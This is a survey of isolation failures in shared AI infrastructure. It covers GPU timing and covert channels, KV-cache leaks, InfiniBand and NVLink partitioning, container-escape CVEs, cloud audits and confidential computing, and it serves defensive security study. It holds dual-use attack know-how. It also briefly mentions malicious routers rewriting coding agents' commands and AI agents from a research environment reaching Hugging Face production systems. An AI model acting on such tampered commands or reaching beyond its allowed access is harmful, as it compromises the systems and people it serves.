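Users of a shared model server can time its replies, even though they can't run measuring programs on the GPU. If the server reuses one user's key-value (KV) cache for another prompt that starts the same way, the second reply begins sooner. A user could guess the beginning of someone else's prompt and learn from the delay whether the guess was right. An operator can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, but the server then has to process the same text again for each one.

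Faults in the serving software can expose much more. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline temporarily after a caching bug showed some users the titles and histories of other people's chats. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, deliberately caused a similar leak on their own server. They exploited a known flaw in an old version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, so that it used the first user's KV cache to answer everyone. When two users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice. The fault breached confidentiality, because Bob learned Alice's name, and integrity, because he got the wrong answer.

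GIFT, the defence that Shi and colleagues propose, keeps users apart without relying on the serving software. Each user's device encrypts the prompt with that user's key, and the serving software handles only the encrypted text. A separate monitor program of 5,600 lines decrypts the prompt just before it reaches the GPU. The monitor also records which user owns each stretch of GPU memory and stops the server from mixing one user's data with another's.

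The basic version of GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle by at most 5%. A version that also protects data from the cloud provider reduced it by up to 10.7%. GIFT isn't designed to stop side channels such as the timing of replies. It doesn't check whether the model's answers are correct, because Shi and colleagues assume that users would notice badly wrong ones. This assumption is weak for a medical model, whose users may have no other way to know the right answer.

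### What does a leak mean for integrity?

A leak alone does not change a model's answers, even if a co-tenant learns, for example, the name of a hospital's model and the length of its replies.

The information can help someone who has another way to tamper with the model. An attacker who knows the name of an open-weight model can download its weights and look for the bits that would do the most damage if flipped. Gu and colleagues also point out that an attacker could write inputs designed to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. If the model's owner has already published its name, the attacker doesn't need a side channel for either. Knowing the name doesn't help with the harder part of a bit-flip attack, which is getting the right weight onto a memory cell that can flip.

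Covert channels have even less to do with integrity. They need a hostile program on the victim's side. That program is a more serious problem for the owner than the leak, because with that much access it might be able to alter the model directly.

These leaks are therefore a minor consideration in choosing between MIG and time-slicing for a safety filter. MIG probably protects against bit flips, which matters more than whether a co-tenant can identify the filter.

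### Defences and their costs

The most complete remedy is to stop sharing the components that leak information. NVIDIA could divide the TLB and the PAGE404 counters among partitions, as it already does with the cache, but this requires new chips. It could also give each partition a fixed share of the PCIe link. Miao and colleagues expect fixed shares to reduce performance, because a busy partition could no longer use capacity that the others leave idle.

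A separate driver for each tenant would close part of the PAGE404 leak, but NVIDIA would first have to support virtual GPUs on Arm. The researchers also warn that the delays might then appear in the manager software the tenants still share.

On existing virtual GPUs, NVIDIA could clear the TLB after every turn. This would eliminate the leak that Jin and colleagues found, but each program would have to rebuild its address translations every few milliseconds. The researchers do not report how large the slowdown would be, but they suspect it would be too great for commercial use.

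Another approach is to drown out the signal. Zhang and colleagues built a program that runs in its own partition, monitors the shared TLB, and floods it with activity when it detects a covert channel. The program disrupted the channel without slowing the other tenants, and it did not lengthen a training run of about 79 minutes. However, it uses extra power and permanently occupies the GPU's smallest partition, which the operator could otherwise rent out.

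A tenant can similarly defend against the cache-timing attack by renting a second partition and running random operations there. Running them in the same partition as the model would save money, but Gu and colleagues warn that this could slow the model considerably. They also suggest combining a model's work into fewer, longer pieces, which gives a neighbour less to observe. That takes a lot of engineering, especially when the model depends on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

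Time-slicing would reveal less if every turn had the same length, as Kim and colleagues propose. The GPU would then sit idle whenever a program finished its work early, which defeats part of the purpose of sharing. Limiting programs' access to precise timers would add less overhead, but they expect attackers to find other ways to measure time.

Answering several requests together is the easiest way to hide the length of individual replies from a co-tenant. Busy services already do this because it makes better use of the GPU. A small medical model that receives one question at a time would have to hold each question until others arrived, so its users would wait longer.

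## Is a separate GPU enough if the server and network are shared?

A tenant with its own GPU is safe from a neighbour who hammers shared GPU memory, and from most of the timing leaks between programs on one chip. But it still shares a network and storage with other customers, and unless it rents the whole host, it also shares the host's memory and sometimes the links between GPUs. Researchers have used some of these shared parts to learn about a neighbour's model, but not to change it. The larger risk to integrity comes from the cluster network, which lets one server write directly into another's memory, so keeping tenants apart depends on the provider's settings.

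### What tenants still share

Each GPU in a server has its own memory, but they all also use the host's memory, which they reach through a memory controller. If a model is too large for its GPU, the operator can keep some of the model's weights in host memory and copy them to the GPU as needed.

Oracle, which rents out large GPU clusters, distinguishes three networks. The front-end network connects servers to storage and the internet. The back-end network carries traffic between the servers of a cluster. The third connects accelerators directly, usually with NVLink, within one server or across a few. A large model loads its weights from storage over the front-end network, and its GPUs then exchange intermediate results over the other two during every calculation.

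The back-end network uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write the memory of another server, including its GPU memory. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) explains that a program first registers an area of memory with its network card. Once two programs have set up a connection, one can read or write the other's registered memory without involving the other server's processor.

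According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), anyone with a valid memory key and the right address can read or write memory remotely without further authentication. The paper warns that a leaked key or a configuration mistake can let one tenant "read or corrupt another's data".

### A timing leak through host memory

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tenant can learn about a model on a different GPU in the same server. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own data in host memory and times the reads. When the other GPU writes to host memory, both compete for the same memory controller, and the attacker's reads slow down. The attacker needs no administrator rights and never accesses the victim's data.

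The delay depends on how widely the victim's writes are spread. At 4 GB per second, writes to a small area of memory caused no clear delay, while writes to a large area added about 80 nanoseconds to each read. The likely cause is the IOMMU, which has to look up more addresses when the writes are spread out, and those lookups also go through the memory controller. Turning off the IOMMU stopped the leak, but it would be a poor remedy because it would remove a defence against Rowhammer attacks on the host.

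Two cooperating programs could use these delays as a covert channel of 20 bits per second with almost no errors. At that speed, a 256-bit cryptographic key would take 13 seconds to send, and 8 GB of model weights would take about a century.

The attacker could also estimate the length of a language model's replies without any help from the victim, because a longer reply keeps the GPU writing for longer. When the researchers set the length of each reply, the rank correlation between the estimated and true lengths was 0.99, where 1 would mean that the attacker put all the replies in the right order. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model generated replies without a set length.

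These figures also leave out the runs in which the attack failed. In three of nine runs with the three larger models, the attacker could not tell where one reply ended and the next began. The method needs requests to arrive one at a time and at least a couple of seconds apart, so it would not work against a busy service.

Reply length can also reveal whether the model refused a request, since refusals are often short. Song and colleagues detected refusals with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955. This measure averages the accuracy on refused and answered requests, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score came from one run of 44 prompts on a very small model with 0.5 billion weights. On a model from the same family with 14 billion weights, the attack scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs and failed in a third. It did not work reliably on Llama 3.1 8B, and it could not work on Mistral 7B, which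 refused only two of 22 prompts. When the attack works, the attacker learns that somebody sent a request the model refused, but not what the request was.

All the models that leaked kept some of their weights in host memory. The researchers also tested a more typical production setup, in which the serving program vLLM ran a model with 7 billion weights and an add-on called LMCache stored its key-value (KV) cache in host memory. This setup did not leak in any of four configurations, even with 48 requests in progress at once, and the attacker could not tell whether the model was active. This is probably because the setup writes to host memory in short bursts, so the average traffic is low. A model that fits entirely in its GPU and rarely uses host memory should be at least as hard to observe.

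The timing signal crossed the boundaries between programs, containers and user accounts, but the researchers ran the attacks on language models only between ordinary programs. They did not test virtual machines (VMs), which the major clouds use to separate tenants that each have whole GPUs to themselves. The signal might cross that boundary too, because a hypervisor gives each VM its own part of host memory but not necessarily its own memory controller.

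An operator can nearly eliminate the leak by assigning tenants to different memory controllers. On a server with two processors, a victim delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones. However, a server with two controllers can separate only two tenants this way, even if it has eight GPUs.

### Leaks through NVLink

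In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) carried out the first timing attacks between separate GPUs. They used NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server in which NVLink connects eight P100 GPUs. Each GPU caches recently used data from its own memory, even when another GPU requested that data. An attacker who reserves some memory on the victim's GPU can therefore observe that GPU's cache from a different one.

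The covert channel carried 3.95 MB per second with a 1.3% error rate, more than a million times the speed of the channel through host memory. Used as a side channel, the same method revealed which program the victim was running and the number of neurons in one layer of a neural network. However, a cloud customer who rents one GPU cannot normally reserve memory on another customer's GPU, so the attack is more realistic on a research server where several people log in to the same operating system.

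*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) measured delays on the NVLink connection itself. When two programs copied data over the same link, each slowed the other down. On a Google Cloud machine with V100 GPUs, a covert channel based on these delays carried about 70 kilobits per second with a 4.78% error rate. Timing alone also identified which of 18 scientific and machine-learning programs a victim was running, with an F1 score of about 97% when the victim used two GPUs and 73% when it used eight.

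In these tests, the attacker and victim ran in the same VM and could copy data between the same GPUs. The tests show a leak between users of one VM, but not between separate cloud customers.

The NVBleed paper also reports an attack between two VMs. The attacker read counters that record NVLink traffic and used them to identify which of 50 animated characters the other VM was rendering, with an F1 score of about 89%. But Zhang and colleagues had created both VMs inside a single machine they rented from Google. They did not show that Google would ever place two customers on GPUs joined by an active NVLink connection.

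The attacker also needs access to the counters, which NVIDIA has let administrators restrict since 2019. That restriction is a weaker obstacle because the major clouds let customers install an older driver in their own VMs. The researchers did not test NVLink generations after the V100's, or the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs in newer servers.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Boundary crossed in the tests |
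|---|---|---|
| Host-memory timing (2026) | Its own GPU, on the same memory controller as the victim | Programs, containers and user accounts |
| *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) | Permission to use memory on the victim's GPU | Programs on one server |
| NVBleed, within a VM (2025) | A program in the victim's VM, using the same NVLink | Programs in one VM |
| NVBleed, between VMs (2025) | An active NVLink to the victim's GPU and access to traffic counters | Two VMs inside one rented machine |

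The host-memory attack comes closest to what a real co-tenant could do, because it needs only the access any customer has to its own GPU. None of the studies demonstrated an attack between two customers whom a cloud provider had placed on the same server.

### How InfiniBand keeps tenants apart

Many AI clusters use InfiniBand for their back-end network. Oracle notes that InfiniBand's designers intended it for supercomputers, where many people share a machine but nobody is trying to attack the others. A program called the subnet manager configures all the switches and network adapters over the same network that the tenants use.

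Partition keys separate the tenants' traffic. Every packet of ordinary traffic carries a 16-bit key that identifies its partition, and the adapters and switches discard packets with the wrong key. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* compares partitions to the virtual networks used on Ethernet and explains that InfiniBand keys are access tokens and are not used for encryption. A partition key therefore stops a packet from reaching the wrong tenant, but it does not hide the packet's contents or show whether anyone has changed them.

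All the machines also belong to a default partition so that the subnet manager can reach them. Each machine can be a full or a limited member, and two limited members cannot communicate with each other. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends giving each tenant a separate partition and making all tenants' machines limited members of the default partition. If a provider makes them full members, every tenant can contact every other through the default partition, even if each tenant also has a separate one.

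Management keys protect the network settings. A switch or adapter rejects any change to its settings that does not include its 64-bit key, so a tenant cannot pose as the subnet manager and change the partitions. A separate key stops an unauthorised subnet manager from replacing the real one. Oracle's *InfiniBand Security* warns that partitioning isolates traffic but "does not protect an InfiniBand fabric", meaning the network as a whole.

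These keys are not enough when a customer has administrator rights on a whole server. The subnet manager recognises each adapter by a hardware identifier, which NVIDIA says helps prevent impersonation. Oracle found that a customer with administrator rights could change this identifier. An attacker might then give their adapter the identifier of another customer's adapter and join that customer's partition. If the subnet manager detected the duplicate, it would disconnect both adapters, including the innocent customer's.

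Oracle records every adapter's identifier at the factory and gives the subnet manager a complete map of the network. If an identifier appears in the wrong place, the subnet manager disables only that connection. Oracle also gives every device its own management key, replaces the keys daily, and blocks customers' servers from sending the packets that a subnet manager uses. NVIDIA's guidance describes most of the same measures, but the operator has to turn them on. NVIDIA now also offers preset security profiles that apply many of them. According to NVIDIA, one profile for clouds with several tenants is based on partition keys, and a stricter one adds full management key protection and request rate limits. A provider that says it uses the multi-tenant settings may therefore mean either profile.

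### Ethernet and shared network cards

Other clusters run RDMA over Ethernet. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that this version lacks access control and that its traffic is easy to forge, even though that traffic reaches a program's memory directly. The provider therefore has to separate tenants in the network itself, usually with virtual networks.

On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, a server cannot use the back-end network until it authenticates. Oracle then configures the switch port for the customer's cluster. The system that makes these decisions runs on a separate network, which customers' servers cannot use to attack it. This design is simpler to defend than InfiniBand, whose subnet manager has to accept some messages from the machines it manages.

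Neither partition keys nor virtual networks stop tenants from competing for the same network card. A card can store information about only a limited number of connections and registered memory regions. In tests for *MTRDMA* (2026), a tenant that used up this space reduced a neighbour's performance by 94.5%. A quota for each tenant cut the loss to 0.08%. This kind of slowdown affects availability, and would affect integrity mainly if it disabled a safety filter.

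### NVLink partitions

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack through NVLink, so several customers may rent different parts of the same NVLink network. By default, all 72 GPUs belong to a single partition and can share memory, according to NVIDIA (2025).

An operator can divide the rack into smaller NVLink partitions. The switches then confine each GPU's memory traffic to its own partition, and no two partitions share an NVLink connection. This would block both NVLink attacks above if the hardware works as NVIDIA describes, though nobody appears to have tested this publicly.

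NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* warns that NVLink partitions do not separate tenants on other networks or in storage. It adds that many operators do not need the partitions, because the job scheduler and "IMEX domains" often provide enough isolation. IMEX is NVIDIA's software for sharing GPU memory between servers, and its domains determine which servers may do so. That may be enough for teams within one company, but if the tenants are strangers, only software would keep one tenant out of another's GPU memory.

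Stronger separation also has drawbacks. Changing the partitions interrupts running jobs and requires the operator to reset the GPUs or restart the servers. NVIDIA argues that fixed partitions would "drastically inhibit resource utilization", because tenants could not use each other's idle GPUs.

Inside a server, software on the host divides the NVSwitch network that connects the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that on an eight-GPU B300 server, the software does this before the tenant's VM starts and outside the tenant's control. The tenant has to trust the provider's software to divide the network correctly, although encrypting the traffic between GPUs could reduce this reliance.

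### Who controls the network processor?

Some providers use a network processor inside each server to keep customers' traffic separate. NVIDIA's BlueField, for example, is a network card with its own Arm processor, memory and operating system. It can apply the firewall rules and virtual networks that enforce this separation, much as the Nitro Cards do at AWS.

This works only if the customer cannot control the card. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes a host-trusted mode, in which the server's administrator can manage the card and replace its software. BlueField cards sold as network processors use this mode by default. In zero-trust mode, only the data centre's administrator can manage the card, through the card itself or a separate management connection. The server cannot install new firmware on it or read its traffic counters. However, the operator can choose each restriction individually,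 so it is worth checking which are in force.

NVIDIA trusts the server's administrator by default, which suits a company that owns its servers. But as Nanos and colleagues point out, a customer who rents a whole server usually becomes its administrator, and the provider needs to restrain that customer. They found at least one server with this access left open. The problem is smaller with customers in VMs, because they would first have to break out of the VM to control the host.

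An altered card can also affect the next customer, because reinstalling the server's operating system does not replace the software on the card. A provider has to reinstall both. Nanos and colleagues add that NVIDIA's reference design uses BlueField for storage traffic. A compromised card could therefore change a model's weights on their way from storage to the server.

### What could a co-tenant read, alter or disrupt?

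| Missing protection | Reading | Altering | Disrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition keys or virtual networks | Other tenants' machine names; registered memory, with a valid memory key | Registered memory, with a valid memory key | Unwanted traffic to other tenants' servers |
| Management keys | The network's layout and settings | Routes and partitions, which could expose a model's traffic | Disconnecting servers |
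| Checks on adapter identity | Traffic meant for the impersonated adapter | Data sent in that adapter's name | Both adapters lose their connection |
| NVLink partitions | Other tenants' GPU memory, if software controls also fail | The same memory | Slower links between GPUs |
| Zero-trust mode on BlueField | Unencrypted traffic through the card | Weights, requests or replies that nothing else authenticates | All traffic through the card |
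| Quotas on a shared network card | Nothing | Nothing | Severe slowdown |

Most entries in the table are inferred from what each protection does, not from experiments on AI models. An exception is the slowdown on a shared network card, which *MTRDMA* measured.

The experiments test confidentiality directly, but the leaks are modest. A neighbour may learn the length of a reply or the type of program, but in these studies it did not learn a model's weights or the text of its prompts. None of the three timing studies altered anything on the victim's GPU.

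The argument for a threat to integrity is based mainly on how the network works. When a model is spread over many servers, those servers have to let other machines write into their memory, so an intruder with the right access could change its contents without Rowhammer. Neither error-correcting code nor a checksum of the weights would reveal a change to the intermediate results that GPUs exchange while they calculate a reply. Wrong network settings are therefore a greater danger to a large model than the published timing attacks, even though there is more experimental evidence for the timing attacks.

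Host memory is also vulnerable to Rowhammer, so it carries some risk to integrity. Song and colleagues cite *Throwhammer*, a 2018 study that caused Rowhammer faults over a network. That study did not involve AI models or GPUs, but it shows that an attacker may be able to change a server's memory without running a program on that server.

A small medical model or safety filter that fits in one GPU can avoid much of this exposure. It does not have to exchange intermediate results with other servers, so its owner can leave the back-end network and NVLink disconnected. It still needs the front-end network to load its weights and receive requests. The owner can encrypt that traffic and check a signature on the weights before loading them, which protects both even if the provider has configured the network badly.

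## How often do software flaws and misconfiguration break the separation?

Nobody has published a rate, but researchers who look for such failures at AI cloud services keep finding them. Since 2024, researchers have escaped from containers, reached other customers' models and altered a reply on its way to another account. Most of these attacks took less work than the Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory. Security researchers rarely write about the services they failed to break into, so these cases can't show what share of providers is vulnerable.

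### Escapes through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

A container normally needs extra software to use a GPU. Most operators install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host's GPUs and driver. Part of the toolkit runs with full privileges on the host, so a flaw in it can let a program break out of its container.

Wiz, a cloud-security company, found such a flaw in 2024. Its researchers had wanted to know whether a shared GPU could expose one customer's models or prompts to another, but they set that question aside when they saw how many openings the toolkit offered. The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, gives an attacker full control of the host once the host runs a container image (the package of files from which a container starts) that the attacker has prepared. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024) lists its severity as 9.0 out of 10.

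Trend Micro found that NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the bypass received its own CVE number and a severity score of 8.3. Wiz then found a separate flaw, CVE-2025-23266, and reported it through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, in May 2025. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious customer could use it to "access, steal, or manipulate" the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another flaw in the toolkit that could let an attacker run code and tamper with data.

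| Flaw | Severity | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in | From report to NVIDIA's public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | 25 days |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | 59 days |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Unknown |

Wiz estimated that the 2024 flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. It put the figure for the 2025 flaw at 37% (The Hacker News, 2025). These figures show how widely organisations use the toolkit, but not how many of them share a host with other customers. If a company runs only its own containers on a host, an escape exposes only that company's data, unless someone has tricked it into running a malicious image.

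A patch also protects nobody until the operator installs it. AWS (2024) had patched machine images ready by 1 October 2024, five days after NVIDIA's notice, but customers had to switch to them themselves. AWS published its Amazon Linux advisory, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025), on the same day that Wiz announced the second flaw.

Some neoclouds were much slower to apply the fix. When Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tested neoclouds between April and July 2026, they could still exploit the 2025 flaw at several of them, at least nine months after NVIDIA had fixed it. They escaped from the container and gained full control of the virtual machine (VM) around it, but did not try to break out of the VM. As with the Rowhammer takeovers, such an escape endangers other customers mainly where a provider puts several customers' containers in one VM or uses no VM.

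### What Wiz found at AI services in 2024

Services that run customers' models also have to run customers' code, because training executes the customer's program and some file formats for trained models can contain code that runs when the service loads the file. In 2024, Wiz reported what it could access from an ordinary customer account at three such services.

The first was Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models. Wiz uploaded a model that gave it a foothold in the service that answers users' requests, and from there obtained credentials that could have given it access to other customers' models. In Spaces, where customers host small AI applications, Wiz could also overwrite other customers' container images in a shared internal store. This directly threatened integrity, since an attacker could have replaced an application without access to its owner's account.

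Hugging Face says it resolved all the issues, tightened the separation between the areas that run models, and began using Wiz's products to monitor its systems. It still allows pickle, the file format that made the first attack possible, because many developers rely on it. It scans pickle files, attaches warnings to dangerous ones, and promotes a safer format called Safetensors.

Wiz researchers reached a queue at Replicate, which runs models for customers on request, that held the prompts and results of all its customers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that they then intercepted a request from a second account of their own and showed that they could change the model's output without needing to touch its weights or the GPU. This is the clearest published case of one tenant altering another's results on a commercial service. Replicate fixed the problem promptly after Wiz reported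 it in January 2024, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

That repair closed only one route to the queue. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), two Wiz researchers, later used the 2024 toolkit flaw to escape from a container at Replicate, found a password on the host and reached the shared queue again. They also used it at DigitalOcean's Paperspace service. From one container, they obtained credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, with access to customers' models, source code and secrets. Both companies worked with Wiz to fix the problems.

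Researchers gained the most extensive access at SAP AI Core, a service on which companies train and run models with their business data. They started with basic customer permissions and became administrators of the whole cluster. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that this let them read customers' private AI files and credentials for other clouds, change SAP's container images, and manipulate the results of customers' models.

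SAP took almost four months to fix all the flaws, finishing on 15 May 2024. It fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the exposed credentials about three weeks after Wiz's report, but Wiz bypassed the fix using two more flaws. Wiz blames the design, in which a single restriction kept customers off the internal network and several services on that network required no password.

Wiz sells protection against this kind of failure, and Hugging Face is now its customer, so neither is a disinterested source. The findings are still hard to doubt, because the affected companies acknowledged them. It is less certain how typical they are, because Wiz chose which services to examine, though its researchers think the same weakness is common wherever a service runs customers' models.

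### The SemiAnalysis audit

Nanos and colleagues made the broadest public check of neoclouds so far. They tested 32 clusters from 25 providers over about four months and looked more briefly at many others. They compared each provider's software with public lists of vulnerable versions, checked its settings, and tried attacks that others had already described, but did not search for unknown flaws.

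Researchers could often learn information about other tenants that the provider should have hidden, through open server-management connections, missing virtual networks, or misconfigured InfiniBand keys, storage permissions or monitoring pages. In other cases they escaped from containers or read another tenant's data. At one provider, they could combine several weaknesses to run code in another tenant's environment.

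That provider ran a single set of Kubernetes management software for all its tenants, against the advice of the software's makers. The researchers first noticed they could see the names of other tenants' workloads. They then found that the cluster's software was more than two years out of date and that the barriers between tenants' networks did not work. These faults gave them three possible ways into a neighbour's environment, and they built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon. The provider set up a second tenant for them to attack, so no real customer was the target. After a few months and several reminders, the provider fixed the problem, mainly by upgrading the management software.

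A different provider gave each customer a monitoring page that showed only that customer's machines, but the key behind the page gave access to every customer's records. The researchers saw usage figures, project names and statistics from model servers belonging to banks, telephone companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The breach affected only confidentiality, and nothing in the account suggests that the key could be used to change a model. The provider fixed the flaw within a week.

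On one InfiniBand network, the audit's researchers could list 532 host and endpoint names, some belonging to other customers, because the provider had left the default partition open. They stopped there and told the provider which keys to change. This test probably took place in November 2025, before the main audit. Nanos and colleagues mention that a provider's marketing team asked them to remove a sentence about visible endpoints, which was based on a test from November.

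On a second network, they could see 80 machines although they had rented four. The provider had not set the management keys and said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before it was ready. It also used a single key of its own that gave full administrator rights on every server in the cluster, so anyone who stole it could have altered any model there.

No one can alter a model with machine names alone, but the names show that a barrier is missing, and its absence could also let an attacker reach the neighbours' servers.

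Outdated software was common. Only a few of the neoclouds tracked security notices automatically, and most of the rest installed updates once a month or less often. Azure, one of the large clouds, also had an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum on its Kubernetes cluster, although the container software there was current. In another comparison, one low-ranked neocloud failed all four of the version checks that Azure passed.

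All the problems had known remedies. Nanos and colleagues verified each repair themselves or received written confirmation from the provider, and none of their 90-day deadlines expired. When some providers ignored or argued with them, they informed those providers' customers and investors. They recommend that providers stop relying on containers alone to separate tenants, stop putting several tenants under one Kubernetes system on shared machines, block customers' access to server management and network processors, and set the InfiniBand keys correctly. They also advise neoclouds to join an NVIDIA programme that gives operators early notice of flaws. They know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

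### How much weight can the audit bear?

The 25 providers are not a random sample. They gave SemiAnalysis clusters for a public ranking, so they knew someone would inspect the machines. They would probably take extra care as a result, which would make the audit understate the problem. But the provider that rushed its cluster might have given an ordinary customer a finished one, so the audit could also overstate the problem.

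SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry, and alarming findings attract subscribers. It doesn't name most of the providers, so outsiders can't check its account or avoid the worst ones. It also doesn't say how many clusters had each failure. It reports that code execution between tenants worked at one provider and that "multiple" providers had the old toolkit flaw, but readers can't calculate a rate for most of the other failures.

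The audit by Nanos and colleagues is good evidence that containers are a weak boundary, but only weak evidence that VMs are. They report in their summary that they broke out of both, although every escape they describe in detail was from a container.

Even with these limits, the code-execution case establishes that a commercial provider had set up its equipment in a way that meant one paying customer could have run code in another's environment, and that the provider did not discover this on its own. Laboratory studies of GPUs have not established this.

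### When an inference provider is compromised

The cluster with the shared Kubernetes software also hosted the inference provider that served open-weight models to the public. The provider's customers had not chosen the cluster and probably did not know about it. According to Nanos and colleagues, a co-tenant could have read their traffic with a simple exploit. An intruder with enough control might also have been able to change the replies, although the researchers do not report doing so.

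For a customer, an altered reply is as bad as an altered model. The encrypted connection to the provider protects the reply only after it leaves the provider's server. If an intruder rewrites the reply before then, it still arrives over a valid connection and in the right format. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) points out that defences which look for anomalies still accept a well-formed alteration, because they do not verify where the reply came from.

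The damage then spreads to everyone who relies on the provider. If a company uses its model to screen messages, an intruder could change every "unsafe" verdict to "safe". Another company may pass its model's replies on to patients or engineers who have never heard of the inference provider. An intruder could also change only one customer's replies, leaving the replies to the operator's own test questions unaltered.

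AI agents make the consequences more direct because they carry out instructions in the model's reply. A coding agent may receive a command to run or a package to install, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that such a command has "the same authority as the developer". If a cloud provider fails to separate two tenants, an attacker could therefore gain control of a computer at a company that never rented a GPU.

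Related attacks already occur outside the laboratory. Many developers reach models through routers, intermediary services that pass requests to several model providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites researchers who found malicious routers in real-world use that can manipulate an agent's commands or steal secrets. The danger there comes from the intermediary itself, but there appears to be no public case of a co-tenant altering an inference provider's replies to real customers.

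As one remedy, the model provider can sign each reply with a secret key so that the customer can detect any later change. This works against a dishonest router but not against an intruder who controls the signing server, which would sign the altered reply too, so the provider would have to keep both the key and the signing step somewhere its co-tenants cannot reach.

### Software flaws and hardware attacks compared

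Software failures usually take less effort to exploit than Rowhammer. Wiz calls the 2025 toolkit flaw "stunningly simple" to exploit, and Nanos and colleagues did their demonstration in an afternoon using only public descriptions. Specialists needed long research to develop the Rowhammer attacks, and error-correcting code slows even the strongest of them to several days.

The gap may widen as AI systems improve. Nanos and colleagues argue that open-weight models now make it trivial to turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack, which leaves operators less time to install patches. They found no matching rise in reported flaws in most of the software they examined. Reports about NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software have surged, but they think heavier use of that software is the more likely reason.

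Software failures also affect a wider range of GPUs than Rowhammer, which has so far worked on only a few workstation and desktop cards. A container escape doesn't depend on the memory type, and Nanos and colleagues demonstrated the 2025 flaw on an H100. Dividing the GPU with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) would not help, because an attacker with full control of the host also controls the driver that all the partitions use. A dedicated GPU in a shared host has the same weakness.

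A dedicated host would keep other customers' containers off the model's machine, but would not have stopped everything Wiz found. The queue at Replicate and the image stores at Hugging Face and SAP served many customers, regardless of which machines ran their models. An intruder who can change a container image or a queued request does not need to share a host with the victim.

Software flaws can be fixed faster than weak memory cells, which stay weak until someone replaces the card. NVIDIA corrected the two toolkit flaws that Wiz reported within weeks of learning about them, and a provider can close an open partition or replace a leaked key in a day. But software repairs have to be repeated. The toolkit has needed several since 2024, one of them because an earlier repair was incomplete. A provider that falls behind leaves its tenants exposed to an attack that anyone can look up.

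There is more evidence of real attacks on AI systems through software, although none of it involves a co-tenant altering a model. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a worldwide campaign that used a known flaw in Ray, a program for spreading AI work over many machines, to seize computing clusters and make them attack others. Nanos and colleagues write that AI agents from OpenAI's research environment reached Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

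The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation of the toolkit flaws as "none" in both MITRE's *CVE-2024-0132* and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), but it made each assessment within days of NVIDIA's notice, before most attackers would have had time to act. There appears to be no public report of GPU Rowhammer being used outside research. Either kind of attack could have gone unnoticed, because an intruder with full control of a host can also change its logs.

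## Does confidential computing make shared hardware safe?

Confidential computing makes a shared server safer because it protects a running model from the software on the host, even after an intruder has taken over that software. However, NVIDIA supports it only for whole GPUs, so it does not yet protect strangers who share one. Someone who can physically open the server can also defeat it.

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware closes to everything else, including the hypervisor and the provider's administrators. Some Intel and AMD processors can create a confidential virtual machine (VM), which runs entirely inside a TEE. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (including the B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000).

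A GPU cannot provide confidential computing alone. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the host processor must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. For AMD processors, NVIDIA recommends the newer SEV-SNP, which also protects against attacks on memory integrity.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

Suppose a company wants to run a medical model on a rented server without trusting the provider. It encrypts the weights and builds a VM image containing the serving software. It also writes a policy listing the hardware, firmware and image it will accept, and gives the policy and the decryption key to a separate key service.

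The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode, resets it and starts the VM. The host processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key unique to that VM, which the hypervisor never has. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its controls.

The NVIDIA driver inside the VM then exchanges numbers with the GPU. Both can use these numbers to calculate a shared secret, but an eavesdropper cannot. They use the secret to produce separate keys for each type of traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists 44 keys in all on an H100.

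The company then uses attestation to check the VM and the hardware it runs on before handing over anything valuable. A verifier sends the VM a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. The VM returns signed evidence about the host processor, the GPU and its own software. The GPU's part of the evidence has 64 records, each with a fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a setting. The GPU signs these records with a key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip.

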